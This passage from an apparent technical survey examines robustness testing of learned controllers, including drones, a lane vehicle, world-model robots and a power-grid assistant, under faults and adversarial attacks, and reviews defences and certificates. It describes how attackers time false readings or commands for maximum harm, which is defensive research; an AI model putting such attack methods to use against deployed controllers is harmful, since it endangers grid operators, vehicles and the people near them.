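| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Strong wind clearly makes the policy worse, but the individual figures are rough. A policy that succeeds in all 20 flights could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%, and the last two rows differ by only three flights.

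Like the return, the success rate can fail to reflect a hazard. With no wind, the success rate was 100%, yet the drone flew closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 metres, which Senczyszyn and colleagues had defined as a hazard. They conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of training, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s, but their own safety constraint does not support this conclusion. They added a penalty for flying too close and trained the policy further in wind, but report no results for the retrained policy.

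The method's list of perturbations includes noisy sensors, a partly blocked field of view, delayed readings, and slow or noisy actuators. The reported results cover only wind and obstacles, such as a cluster of three trees that lowered the success rate to 90% in still air. They are therefore evidence about changed dynamics and surroundings, not about false observations or altered actions. Testing a grid of wind speeds can also miss the worst case, because a gust timed for when the drone passes the tree could do more harm than a steady wind.

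### Guide words and assurance arguments

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, starts from the parts of a system rather than from a hazard. A team of experts goes through the parts and combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late" with what each part handles. For the lane vehicle's distance reading, "less" gives the dangerous error and "more" gives one that usually helps. HAZOP lists both, whereas an STPA analyst starting from the hazard would find only the first.

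Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, extend HAZOP to systems with learned components. Their method, HILLS, covers the whole system, the development of the learned component and the inside of the network. They tried it on an underwater vehicle that has to find a dock. At system level, missing camera data (the guide word "no") leads to an erratic path, and an acoustic guidance system is one remedy. At development level, an attack on data collection poisons the training data. The published analysis is limited to the vehicle's perception and excludes its learned motion planner, so it does not cover altered motor commands.

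HILLS adds the guide word "perturbed" and reserves it for changes by an external attacker. The same false reading can then appear twice, as "wrong" if a fault caused it and as "perturbed" if an attacker did. This repetition has some use, because the two causes may need different defences. A bigger weakness is that each deviation concerns only one part of the system. A team could rate a small false command and a small false reading as each harmless, and miss that together they can take the lane vehicle off the road unnoticed.

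Neither STPA nor HAZOP settles whether a controller is safe enough to use. *AMLAS-RL*, a framework that Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, set out, organises the evidence for such a decision into six stages, from safety requirements to deployment. A separate team verifies the controller with a plan that the developers have not seen. In their example, a simulated delivery vehicle has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones:

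| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets the requirements in general but fails the first two when it starts near the obstacle, and they send it back for redesign. The difference in the first row is within the sampling error of 500 and 250 trials, so the second row is the stronger reason for redesign. Even the average of 15.5 does not prove that the vehicle meets that requirement, because the limit applies to every mission. No one altered the vehicle's signals in any of these trials.

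### Likelihood when an adversary chooses the moment

A requirement such as "at most 10% of missions" is based on the assumption that conditions vary by chance. This is reasonable for wind, which does not respond to the drone, so an engineer can multiply the drone's failure rate at each wind speed by how often that speed occurs. The assumption can fail for an attacker, who may wait until the drone is next to a tree.

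Suppose gusts push the limited lane vehicle more than about 0.48 from the middle 1% of the time. At that distance, two consecutive readings with the harmful error of 0.6 take it past the point of no return. A sensor fault that produces such a pair of readings at a random moment has about a 1% chance of causing a loss. An attacker who can see the vehicle's position can wait for such a gust before introducing the same error, so the chance is close to 100% with the same controller.

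An attacker can also make failures coincide. Multiplying the failure rates of several sensors is valid only if they fail independently. Thomas illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander, whose three touchdown sensors could give a false signal while working. An assessor who assumed that all three had to fail before the software registered a false touchdown might put the probability at one in a billion, which would be too low. A false signal on a link that all three sensors share would invalidate the calculation in the same way.

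Imrie and colleagues' model checking also produced a figure that does not apply under attack. They estimated the transition probabilities of a simplified model from 5,000 trials and calculated a 5.8% chance of hitting the obstacle. An attacker who changes the readings or commands changes those probabilities. The frequency ratings in Villalobos-Arias and colleagues' list of risk factors have the same problem when the factor is an adversary.

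Qi and colleagues suggest setting the probability of some threats to 100% in the network of causes they draw up for HILLS. This is the right assumption for working out what an attack would do, but it gives an attack that needs only a cheap transmitter the same weight as one that needs control of every sensor and motor. It is more useful to judge separately whether a loss follows if an attacker has a given kind of access and budget, and who could obtain that access and would want to. Tests can examine the first question, and a certificate can sometimes settle it. Past frequencies are weak evidence for the second, since attackers change their behaviour once a method becomes cheaper or a defence appears.

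Analysts can still rank attacks by what they require. From the middle of the lane, an attacker limited to errors of 0.6 needs five false readings in a row to make a loss inevitable, but one who can wait for a gust needs only two. Stronger steering or a second position sensor on a separate link would make both attacks harder. Neither measure depends on an estimate of how often attackers will try.

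## Designing robustness tests from the classification

To test a controller under perturbation, an engineer has to choose the component to perturb, the mode (random, adversarial or a lasting shift), the frequency, the budget and the measure of harm. The classification helps mainly with the choice of component, and each of the other choices can change the result. For the lane vehicle, which steers by −0.7 times its reading, one test might look like this:

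| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Component | Position reading |
| Mode | Adversarial, with the worst permitted error each time |
| Frequency | Every step |
| Budget | Error of at most 0.8 |
| Measure | Whether the vehicle leaves the lane |

A vehicle that starts at 0.8 fails this test at the second step. If the errors are drawn uniformly at random between −0.8 and 0.8, the vehicle leaves the road about once in 20,000 steps, because leaving requires several large errors in a row in the same direction. A tester who ran 100 random trials of 50 steps each would have roughly a three-in-four chance of seeing no failure.

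How often the perturbation occurs also matters. A vehicle that starts in the middle of the lane tolerates sensor errors of up to 0.71 at every step, 1.07 at every second step and 1.34 at every fourth, since it steers back in between. *The ART of CityLearn* (Broda-Milian, 2024), a thesis on attacks against learned energy controllers, includes frequency in the budget as the share of observations perturbed, along with which measurements are perturbed and by how much.

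### Robust-Gymnasium

Gu and colleagues designed Robust-Gymnasium so that a user can make most of these choices by changing settings. The user picks a task, a disruptor, and the disruptor's mode and timing. There are more than sixty tasks, ranging from two-dimensional games to a humanoid robot with two hands. Nearly all of them support random noise on observations, actions and rewards. Changes to the environment, the hardest class to reimplement, have the least coverage because they work mainly with the walking robots and some of the robot arms.

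Applying a disruptor during both training and testing measures whether an algorithm can learn despite the disturbance, while applying it only during testing measures whether a trained controller can withstand a disturbance that was absent from its training.

| Algorithms | Task | Perturbation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: PPO, SAC | HalfCheetah | Gaussian noise on observations or actions, standard deviation 0.1 or 0.15 | Return fell quickly as noise grew, especially if training had no noise |
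| Robust: OMPO | Ant, Hopper | Varying gravity and wind for Ant, varying body shape for Hopper | Much lower return than under constant conditions |
| Robust: RSC, ATLA, DBC | Robot arm opening a door or lifting an object | Two features changed together, such as the door's distance and its handle's height | RSC was the most stable |
| Safe: PCRPO, CRPO | Walker2d | Gaussian noise on actions or on the reported cost, standard deviation 0.15 or 0.3 | CRPO got worse quickly, while PCRPO did better with noise than without |
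| Multi-agent: MAPPO, IPPO | HalfCheetah controlled by two agents | Noise on observations, actions or rewards | Both got worse, but less so if the noise affected only some agents |

Gu and colleagues present these results as learning curves, so most of the numbers in their text are experimental settings, such as the range of Ant's gravity, which varied from normal to double. Each single-agent curve comes from only three training runs.

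The robust, safe and multi-agent algorithms trained with the disturbance present. Only the standard algorithms were also tested with noise that was absent during training. The results therefore don't show whether a controller from a robust or safe algorithm would withstand a fault that was absent during training, which an engineer has to know before using one.

The ranking of the robust algorithms also depends on the class of perturbation. RSC addresses misleading correlations between features, the kind of change made in the door and lifting tasks. ATLA trains against an adversary that falsifies observations, so its weaker result on those tasks doesn't show how well it handles false observations. The PCRPO result is also specific to the perturbation tested. When Gu and colleagues added noise to the observations instead, in a supplementary experiment, both safe algorithms earned less reward.

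Gu and colleagues also used a large language model as an adversary against PPO on the Ant robot. They gave it the robot's readings and latest two rewards, and prompted it to revise the readings slightly, with noise between 0.2 and 0.8. These attacks lowered the return more than uniform noise from the same range did, and attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500. But the prompt contains no information about the policy, so the language model has little basis for targeting it, and its attacks are probably far from the worst case.

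The uniform noise in this comparison is also an unusual baseline because it ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 and is never negative, so it amounts to a constant error of 0.5 with some scatter. That constant error in the sensor would hold the lane vehicle 0.7 from the middle, whereas scatter around zero would leave it near the middle on average. A test report should therefore give the mean of any random noise as well as its spread.

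### A benchmark for world models

Some controllers that work from camera images include a world model, a network that compresses each image into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. The policy acts on this internal state, which carries over from step to step. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four such controllers from the Dreamer family on ten robot-arm tasks and ten balance and movement tasks.

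They perturbed only the images. Their attacks differ in which quantity inside the controller the attacker tries to disturb:

- Policy divergence makes the probabilities of the actions differ as much as possible from the normal ones.
- Policy entropy makes the choice of action as random as possible.
- Value suppression makes the controller's estimate of future reward as low as possible.
- Latent drift moves the internal state as far as possible from its normal value.
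- Dynamics consistency creates the largest mismatch between the internal state that the model predicted and the one it infers from the new image.

Despite its name, the dynamics-consistency attack is an observation attack and leaves the robot's real dynamics unchanged.

The attacker knows the network's weights and computes each perturbation in one gradient step or ten. Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores over a range of budgets, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, with 20 runs per setting. These are the scores of R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four overall:

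| Perturbation | Robot-arm tasks | Balance and movement tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Policy divergence | 0.587 | 0.351 |
| Policy entropy | 0.468 | 0.381 |
| Value suppression | 0.497 | 0.350 |
| Latent drift | 0.597 | 0.391 |
| Dynamics consistency | 0.651 | 0.421 |

Controllers score much higher under random noise than under any of the attacks, but the published average for each controller includes the random-noise score. For R2-Dreamer on the balance and movement tasks, that average is 0.452, while the average for the five attacks alone is 0.379.

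Across 80 combinations of controller and task, value suppression did the most harm of the five attacks in 32, policy entropy in 28 and policy divergence in 12. A tester who used only policy divergence, the attack designed to change the actions as much as possible, would have missed the most harmful attack in 85% of the combinations.

The success of value suppression also gives reason to doubt that these attacks come close to the worst case. For the lane vehicle, the same method picks an error that helps. None of the five attacks estimates how a false image will affect the rest of the run or learns from practice against the controller. Zhang and colleagues mention another method, WMAttack, whose automated search found stronger attacks than manual selection did.

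Zhang and colleagues also varied the timing of the perturbations on four of the balance and movement tasks. R2-Dreamer's average score was 0.58 with every image perturbed, 0.77 with every second image perturbed and 0.94 with every fourth. It was 0.75 with perturbations only in the first half of the run and 0.81 with perturbations only in the second half. They attribute the lower score under early attacks to the controller's memory, which may keep a corrupted internal state after the attack stops.

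Memory may well play a part, but these results don't show that it does, because the lane vehicle has no memory and also tolerates larger errors when they are less frequent. The vehicle is also more vulnerable to a single early error if it starts near the edge. To isolate the effect of memory, a tester could replace the controller's internal state with an uncorrupted one when the attack stops, then compare recovery with and without the replacement.

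Keeping a controller's weights secret gave little protection in this benchmark. On one reaching task, images perturbed to mislead one controller, Dreamer-InfoNCE, reduced the other three to average scores of only about 0.23 to 0.24. A tester without access to a controller's weights can therefore learn something about its robustness by testing it on perturbations made against a similar controller.

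### A power-grid assistant with false data

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) reports tests of a learned assistant for managing congestion on a power grid. In the intended use, a human dispatcher checks the network every five minutes, and the assistant recommends actions such as reconnecting a line at a substation. In the tests, the assistant acted directly on a simulated network with 14 connection points. The results are averages over 35 runs, each lasting up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks of operation.

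Three perturbation agents changed the assistant's measurements of generation, load and power flow. The grid itself stayed as it was.

1. The random agent imitates faults in the measuring system. At each step it starts a new fault with a set probability, from 20% to 100%. The fault affects one measurement, which drops to zero in a fifth of cases and is otherwise multiplied by a random factor. Faults last six steps on average, so at 100% about six are active at once.
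2. The gradient agent has no access to the network's weights. It estimates gradients by querying the network, then uses them for projected gradient descent. Its aim is to make the assistant's preferred action less attractive, and it attacks at every step.
3. The trained agent learns by reinforcement learning when and how to attack. It can do nothing, replace up to three measurements with zero or a very large number, or use estimated gradients to push the assistant towards a particular action.

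The gradient attacks may change each measurement by at most 10%. Tjhay and colleagues took this limit from Zheng and colleagues, who stated that state estimation doesn't detect errors up to that size. Grid operators use state estimation to check measurements against each other and against the physics of the network. Tying the limit to a real safeguard gives it a better justification than most attack studies offer for theirs. But because state estimation checks for consistency, whether it misses an attack depends on the whole pattern of changes as well as their size. Tjhay and colleagues don't report running a state estimator on their perturbed data. Broda-Milian did apply detection methods to attacks on an energy controller and found that attacks with constrained perturbations were hard to detect.

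The limit also can't apply to the trained agent's replacements, since changing a measurement to zero is an error of 100%. The trained agent could therefore make larger changes than the gradient agent, and it also had a better strategy.

### What the measures showed

Tjhay and colleagues measured robustness by total reward, the number of steps before the grid failed, reward per action, and how often and how much the assistant's actions changed. Under random faults and the gradient agent, reward and survival time mostly stayed above 90% of their normal values, except when the fault probability was 100%. Under the trained agent, reward, survival time and reward per action fell below 30%.

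Recovery was measured by comparing the reward over time with that of an unperturbed run. The three measures were how long each dip took to reach its lowest point, how long the recovery took, and the area between the two curves.

| Measure | Random faults, 20% | Random faults, 40% | Random faults, 100% | Gradient agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed actions per 1,000 steps | 6.1 | 14.8 | 33.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 |
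| Similarity of new action to old (1 = identical) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.025 |
| Dips in reward per 1,000 steps | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Steps to the lowest point of a dip | 479 | 436 | 431 | 476 | 424 |
| Area between reward curves per 1,000 steps | 47 | 146 | 78 | 10 | 109 |

The number of changed actions predicts harm poorly. Random faults at 100% changed almost two-thirds as many actions as the trained agent did, and the resulting actions differed even more from the originals. Yet the grid survived far longer under the random faults, presumably because the trained agent chose moments when a wrong action mattered.

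The recovery measures are even more misleading, because a grid that has blacked out can't dip again. They make the trained agent look like the mildest disturbance, with the fewest dips and the quickest descent to the lowest point. A tester should report recovery only alongside the share of runs that ended in failure. The area between the curves also rises and falls erratically as random faults become more frequent, which suggests that 35 runs are too few for this measure.

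The gradient agent's weak result may also come from an error in its attack formula. Tjhay and colleagues want the attack to lower the score of the assistant's preferred action, but their printed formula moves every positive measurement in the direction that raises that score. This may be only a misprint, but if the program uses the same formula, the attack mostly reinforced the assistant's choices, and the high survival rate is not evidence of robustness.

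The same doubt applies to the map of the grid's weak points, which is based on the gradient agent's results. It marks power lines and the load at one substation as vulnerable, but it rests on fewer than 500 changed actions, at a rate of 1.7 per 1,000 steps. A map based on the trained agent's attacks would be a better guide to which meters to duplicate.

### Why the study tested only observations

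Tjhay and colleagues list four targets for an attack (the state, the reward, the action and the model) but test only false measurements. They argue that rewards and models are kept in secure computer systems, from which operators can quickly restore or retrain them. They also argue that commands pass through operational systems with high security standards, and that an attacker who knows little about the network's layout could do little with them. Measurements, however, are often missing or wrong even without an attacker.

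Leaving out rewards and models is reasonable because the assistant had finished learning, and a changed model would be a different policy.

The case for leaving out actions is much weaker. It covers only attackers, but actions can also go wrong in ordinary intended use, when a switch jams or a dispatcher rejects a recommendation or carries it out late. It is also unclear whether commands are better protected than measurements. Tjhay and colleagues' random agent imitates failures in the grid's supervisory control and data acquisition system. Such systems usually carry both measurements and commands, so an intruder who can rewrite the measurements may be well placed to alter commands too.

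The assumptions about the attacker's knowledge are also inconsistent. An attacker on the command side supposedly doesn't know the network's layout, but the trained agent practised against the assistant in a full simulation of that network. Blocking a command requires no knowledge of the layout.

Tjhay and colleagues' list of four targets omits changed dynamics. The targets match the classes in a survey they cite, by Ilahi and colleagues, which has no separate class for dynamics. A storm that brings down a line changes how the grid responds to every later action. Tjhay and colleagues mention extreme weather as a cause of congestion, but with no class for such events, they gave no reason for leaving them out of the perturbation tests. Including dynamics in the list would at least have made the omission visible.

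A tester could fill part of this gap with little extra work by using the same simulator and measure of survival, but delaying or dropping a share of the assistant's actions, or disconnecting a line during the run. The study supports conclusions about the assistant's response to false data, but not yet about its robustness in general.

### Stability and reachability in the ISO standard

Tjhay and colleagues relate their measures to ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on proving the robustness of neural networks. The standard, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. Reachability is whether an AI agent can reach a given set of states in a given environment. In the grid study, the number and similarity of changed actions correspond to stability,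 and the number of steps before a blackout corresponds to reachability.

Reachability is a more useful property than stability for safety. A change of action may be harmless, since two different switching actions may relieve the same overloaded line. A controller can also be very stable and still unsafe, like the lane rule −0.4o. Stability concerns only changes to the input. A draft of another part of the ISO/IEC standard defines it as invariant output under "specified perturbations on input", so testers must at least state the perturbations. Testers can also examine reachability under altered commands or changed dynamics by treating these as part of the environment.

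The two properties also need evidence that the grid study does not provide. The standard distinguishes demonstrating robustness statistically from proving it by formal analysis, which can yield a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Surviving any number of runs does not prove robustness, although a single blackout is a counterexample.

An average survival time of 95% could mean that every run ended slightly early, or that one run in twenty failed at once and the rest were normal. Reporting the number of failed runs and the time of the earliest failure would distinguish these cases.

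### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment (paragraph 4). They must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance (paragraph 5). Where appropriate, measures against these attacks must cover manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

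Paragraph 4 therefore applies most naturally to tests with random faults and lasting shifts, and paragraph 5 to tests with adversaries. Both paragraphs cover more than observations. For example, a jammed switch is a fault within the system, a fallen line is a change in its environment, and an attacker who alters commands sent to the grid arguably alters the system's outputs. A provider who tested only false measurements would therefore have evidence for only part of each paragraph.

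The Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness but sets no pass mark, and it leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. Tjhay and colleagues leave thresholds to future work with grid operators. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) objects that the Act treats robustness mainly as resilience to technical faults, with backups and fail-safe plans as the main remedy. A backup that helps when a part visibly fails offers little protection from a false reading that looks normal.

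These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The December 2027 date would apply to a grid assistant if it counts as high-risk, as Tjhay and colleagues assume. For high-risk systems under Annex I of the Act, which covers products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Many learned robot controllers would probably be in this group.

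### Weak attackers and misdirected ones

A controller can pass an adversarial test because the adversary is poor. Training the adversary by reinforcement learning helps but can introduce its own faults. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) studied these faults with a simulated delivery robot in a factory. The robot had a conventional controller, while a simulated worker learned to cause collisions. They excluded collisions in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind, since these would not reveal a flaw in the robot.

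In one version, the worker received a reward at each step for being close to the moving robot, and a much larger reward for a collision. The worker often learned to step in front of the robot, trigger its emergency stop, step away so that it started again, and repeat this until time ran out. It could collect enough reward from near misses that it didn't need a collision. A tester who looked only at the worker's rising reward would have thought the search was going well.

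Huck and colleagues rewarded the adversary only for the most dangerous moment of each run. It then caused more collisions than random behaviour in 24 of 27 comparisons, but did not find many more kinds of collision. With a small safety zone around the robot and a head-on start, the trained adversaries and random behaviour each found five of the nine possible kinds. The number of failures found is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a search was, and testers should also sort failures by type.

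A defence can also make an attacker look weak. Zhang and colleagues tried compressing or smoothing the images before they reached the controller. This recovered part of the lost performance, but less when the attacker accounted for the processing. A test of a defended controller should include an attacker who knows the defence.

### Budgets, repetitions and combinations

Averaging a controller's score over perturbation budgets can hide the point at which it fails. Suppose one controller works perfectly up to half the largest budget and then fails completely, while another loses half its score under the smallest perturbation and no more after that. Both average about 0.5 on a scale like that of ARB4WM, but an engineer whose sensor errors stay in the lower half of the range would want the first. It is more informative to search for the smallest perturbation that causes a loss and compare it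 with the perturbations the component can produce.

Perturbation budgets also have to be in the same units before they can be compared. If the pixel values in ARB4WM run from 0 to 1, the largest budget in its timing tests, 0.12, is about 31 of 255 brightness levels. An undefended Pong policy failed completely under changes of a single level. To find out which controller is more robust, someone would have to test both with the same budget.

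The number of runs needed depends on the failure rate the tester wants to rule out. If a controller completes 35 randomly chosen runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be about 8%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below 1% requires 299 runs without a failure. These figures apply only to randomly chosen conditions, so they do not cover attacks, in which the attacker chooses the conditions deliberately.

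More runs of one controller also provide little evidence about the algorithm that trained it. The 20 random seeds in ARB4WM vary the evaluation runs, not the training, so a controller retrained with the same algorithm might rank differently. An engineer approving one finished controller needs many test runs of it, but choosing a training method requires several independently trained controllers. Robust-Gymnasium's three per setting are few for that purpose.

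Finally, tests of single components can miss a failure that needs several small changes. If the lane vehicle's sensor error is at most e, its action error at most b, and its growth factor rises by D, its deviation satisfies

|xₜ₊₁| ≤ (0.5 + D)|xₜ| + 0.7e + b.

The vehicle is safe from every starting point in the lane exactly when

0.7e + b + D ≤ 0.5.

When only one perturbation acts, the limit is about 0.71 for e and 0.5 for each of b and D. If the tester sets each perturbation to about half its limit, with e = 0.35, b = 0.25 and D = 0.25, the vehicle passes every single-perturbation test by a wide margin and every two-perturbation test narrowly. When all three act together, the left side of the condition is 0.745, and a vehicle that starts in the middle moves to 0.50, 0.87 and 1.14, leaving the road at the third step.

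Robust-Gymnasium allows such combinations, but the experiments in the table above perturb one class at a time. Testing every combination of component, mode, frequency and budget would be impractical for most systems, and many would be implausible. Hazard analysis can narrow the choice to changes that share a cause. For example, heavy rain can both blur a car's camera and make the road slippery, so a test that adds rain to the images but keeps the road dry would leave out part of the hazard.

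## Training and certificates against each class of perturbation

A controller that passes a test may still fail under a perturbation the tester did not try. A designer can reduce this risk by training the controller under perturbation, and can sometimes rule it out within a stated budget by proving a certificate. The lane vehicle already has a certificate, since sensor errors of up to 0.71 can never take it off the road if it starts in the lane. Certificates for neural networks are much weaker, and most concern false observations.

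### Penalising changes in the action

The obvious defence against false observations is to attack the controller while it trains. In the experiments of *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, this made PPO controllers much worse. Each cell gives the average return without an attack and then under the most harmful of five attacks:

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
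|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,168; 734 | 4,620; 914 | 5,271; 884 |
| Attacks on half of the steps | 174; 42 | −11; −12 | 234; 98 |
| Penalty on changed actions | 3,523; 1,403 | 4,912; 2,468 | 6,624; 6,074 |

The choice of training attack may partly explain this. The attack searched for the false state with the lowest V, which in the lane example is a reading that helps the vehicle.

The method in the last row leaves the observations alone and adds a penalty to the training objective. If μ(s) is the average action in state s, the penalty is, up to scaling,

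κ Σ max over s̃ in B(s) of |μ(s̃) − μ(s)|²,

where the sum runs over the states visited and κ sets the weight. For a controller that picks from a list of actions, the penalty instead applies when a permitted false state could make another action look better than the chosen one. The training program has to estimate the maximum at every state. It can search for the worst s̃ with noisy gradient steps, as in the table, or calculate an upper bound on the change.

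Increasing the penalty weight κ can make the controller less safe, so a designer has to choose κ by testing under attack. Suppose a program chooses among the three lane rules by their return from 0.8, minus κ times the square of the largest steering change that a sensor error of 0.6 can cause. It selects −1.2o if κ is below about 0.54, −0.7o if κ is between 0.54 and 5.75, and −0.4o if κ is higher. Only −0.4o lets the vehicle leave the road under such errors.

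### Training with a learned attacker

ATLA, the method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, trains the attacker too. Like RARL, it freezes each side in turn while the other learns.

A single round of training can make the controller worse. Suppose the lane vehicle always starts at 0.8 and the attacker has learned to subtract 0.6 from every reading. While the attacker stays frozen, the controller can learn to add 0.6 back, which restores perfect control. If the attacker then switches to adding 0.6, the controller steers as if the vehicle were 1.2 further to one side than it is. The vehicle moves from 0.8 to −0.44 and then to −1.06, which is off the road. The original rule would have kept it on the road under any reading error of up to 0.6. Later rounds should correct the problem, but a designer who stops too early may deploy a controller that has adapted to only one attacker.

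Alternation also requires a lot of training, because the attacker has to learn again whenever the controller changes. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) presents a method that does not rely on alternation.

### Keeping the task learnable

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, published in January 2026, uses the example of a narrow bridge to illustrate the problem of an attacker that is too strong. A robot can cope with badly corrupted observations on open ground, but not while crossing the bridge. If the bridge is the only route, no amount of training will help the robot cross it under such corruption.

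The proposed remedy limits the attacker separately in each situation. For a given state and action, let Q_normal be the best achievable expected return without an attack, and Q_worst the best achievable against the strongest attack in the budget. An attack is α-reward-preserving if a policy adapted to it can still achieve at least

Q_worst + α(Q_normal − Q_worst).

If Q_normal is 100, Q_worst is 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must still allow a return of 68. The controller can still learn to prefer a safer route, but only if the gain in worst-case return exceeds roughly α/(1 − α) times the loss in normal return. For α = 0.6, that factor is 1.5.

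The best achievable returns are unknown in practice, so the program estimates them from a slowly updated copy of the current controller. A gradient attack sets the direction of each perturbation. A separate network predicts the return for 40 possible sizes, and the program takes the largest size that preserves enough of the return as a limit. It then draws the actual size from an exponential distribution with only 1% of its probability above that limit, so the average attack is about a fifth of the limit.

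The experiments used the simulated robot HalfCheetah. A controller was trained for 20 million steps in the ordinary way and then for another 30 million under attack, with three random seeds per setting. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Controllers trained with a constant attack size did well mainly against that size. Training with uniformly random sizes gave broader robustness, but the controller trained with α = 0.6 had a higher return both without an attack and at every attack size in the main comparison. Under two other kinds of attack, controllers trained with a constant attack size sometimes did slightly better than it at that size.

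The evidence is limited to one robot and to false observations, and the returns appear only in graphs. The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Mixing frequent weak attacks with occasional strong ones might help even if attack size did not depend on the state, and neither baseline used such a mixture. All the test attacks were random or took a single gradient step, so a trained attacker might do more damage.

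The method weakens the attacker most in critical situations such as the bridge, where a real attacker would gain the most by attacking. This is reasonable during training, but the final test of safety needs an attacker that isn't weakened in this way.

### Does robustness carry over?

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari controllers on images altered by changes in brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, small rotations, shifts or changes in perspective. None of these alterations requires knowledge of the policy. The controllers were trained normally, with the penalty described above (SA-DDQN), or with a related defence called RADIAL.

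Korkmaz concludes that the defended controllers were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to several of these changes. The clearest result came from gradually increasing the brightness, where adding between 3.1 and 20 to each pixel made the defended controller fail almost completely but hardly affected the ordinary one.

The results are mixed at fixed settings, which Korkmaz carried over from tests of ordinary controllers. Most controllers lost nearly all of their score, which left little to compare. The largest difference favors the defence. In the game BankHeist, blur lowered the SA-DDQN controller's score by 0.3% and the ordinary controller's by 98%.

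In the MDP scheme all of these changes belong to the observation class, so robustness to one perturbation may not extend to others in the same class. This does not contradict the defences' guarantees, because the 2020 training covered changes of at most one brightness level out of 255, and a shift of 3.1 levels exceeds that limit. Korkmaz suggests that training against fine-grained noise makes controllers more vulnerable to changes in coarser features of the image. The supporting analysis describes the perturbed images but does not show what fails inside the network.

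Sun and colleagues' later SHIFT-O results in Pong can neither confirm nor refute Korkmaz's conclusion, because the defended and undefended controllers both received the lowest possible score.

The evidence that training against one class of perturbation helps with another is more encouraging for actions and dynamics. Training against altered actions or added forces has often helped with changed mass or friction, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* notes the same for methods with adversarial dynamics. However, most of those tests did not search for the worst case. Training against false observations is less likely to help with changed dynamics, which may require the controller to react more strongly to what it observes rather than less.

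### Bounding a network's output

To certify an action, a program has to account for every observation in B(s), and there are far too many to try one by one. The program can instead pass a range of inputs through the network, layer by layer, and calculate a range that must contain every possible output.

Suppose the lane vehicle is at 0.8 and its sensor error is at most 0.6, so the reading lies between 0.2 and 1.4. The network has two hidden units that each pass on a positive reading unchanged, and its output subtracts 1.7 times the first unit's value from the second's. For a positive reading o, the output is therefore −0.7o, the familiar rule.

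1. Each hidden unit lies between 0.2 and 1.4.
2. The output is at least −1.7 × 1.4 + 0.2 = −2.18 and at most −1.7 × 0.2 + 1.4 = 1.06.
3. The next position is therefore at most 0.96 + 1.06 = 2.02.

The bound is valid but useless, since the true worst case is 0.82. The calculation allows one unit to be at its lowest value while the other is at its highest, although the two are always equal. Methods based on linear relaxation track how each unit depends on the input and would give the exact answer here. These methods also lose accuracy in large networks, though usually less.

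The 2020 paper used such bounds to find the share of a controller's actions it could certify, meaning that no permitted perturbation could change them. When each pixel could change by at most one brightness level and training used the same bounds, the share was 100% in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. A failed certificate is weak evidence of a vulnerability, because a Pong controller trained with the search-based penalty also kept its perfect score under attack, yet the program could certify none of its actions.

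Certifying a whole run is harder than certifying single actions. If every action in a run has a certificate, no attack within the budget can change that run or its return. But if even one action is uncertified, an attack may change it and lead to states that the program never checked, so a 98.4% certification rate gives no guarantee for a run of BankHeist.

A controller can also use these bounds while it operates. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews earlier methods, including CARRL, which selects the action with the highest lower bound on Q over all the states that the observation might represent.

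### Smoothing a policy with noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network. It adds random noise to every observation and uses the results of many noisy runs to bound what an attacker could achieve. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, describe the procedure for a whole run:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation, run the controller many times and record the returns.
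2. For each level of return, find the share of runs that reached it, and subtract a margin for sampling error. Call the result p.
3. Under attack, the probability of reaching that level is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
4. Combine the levels into a lower bound on the expected return.

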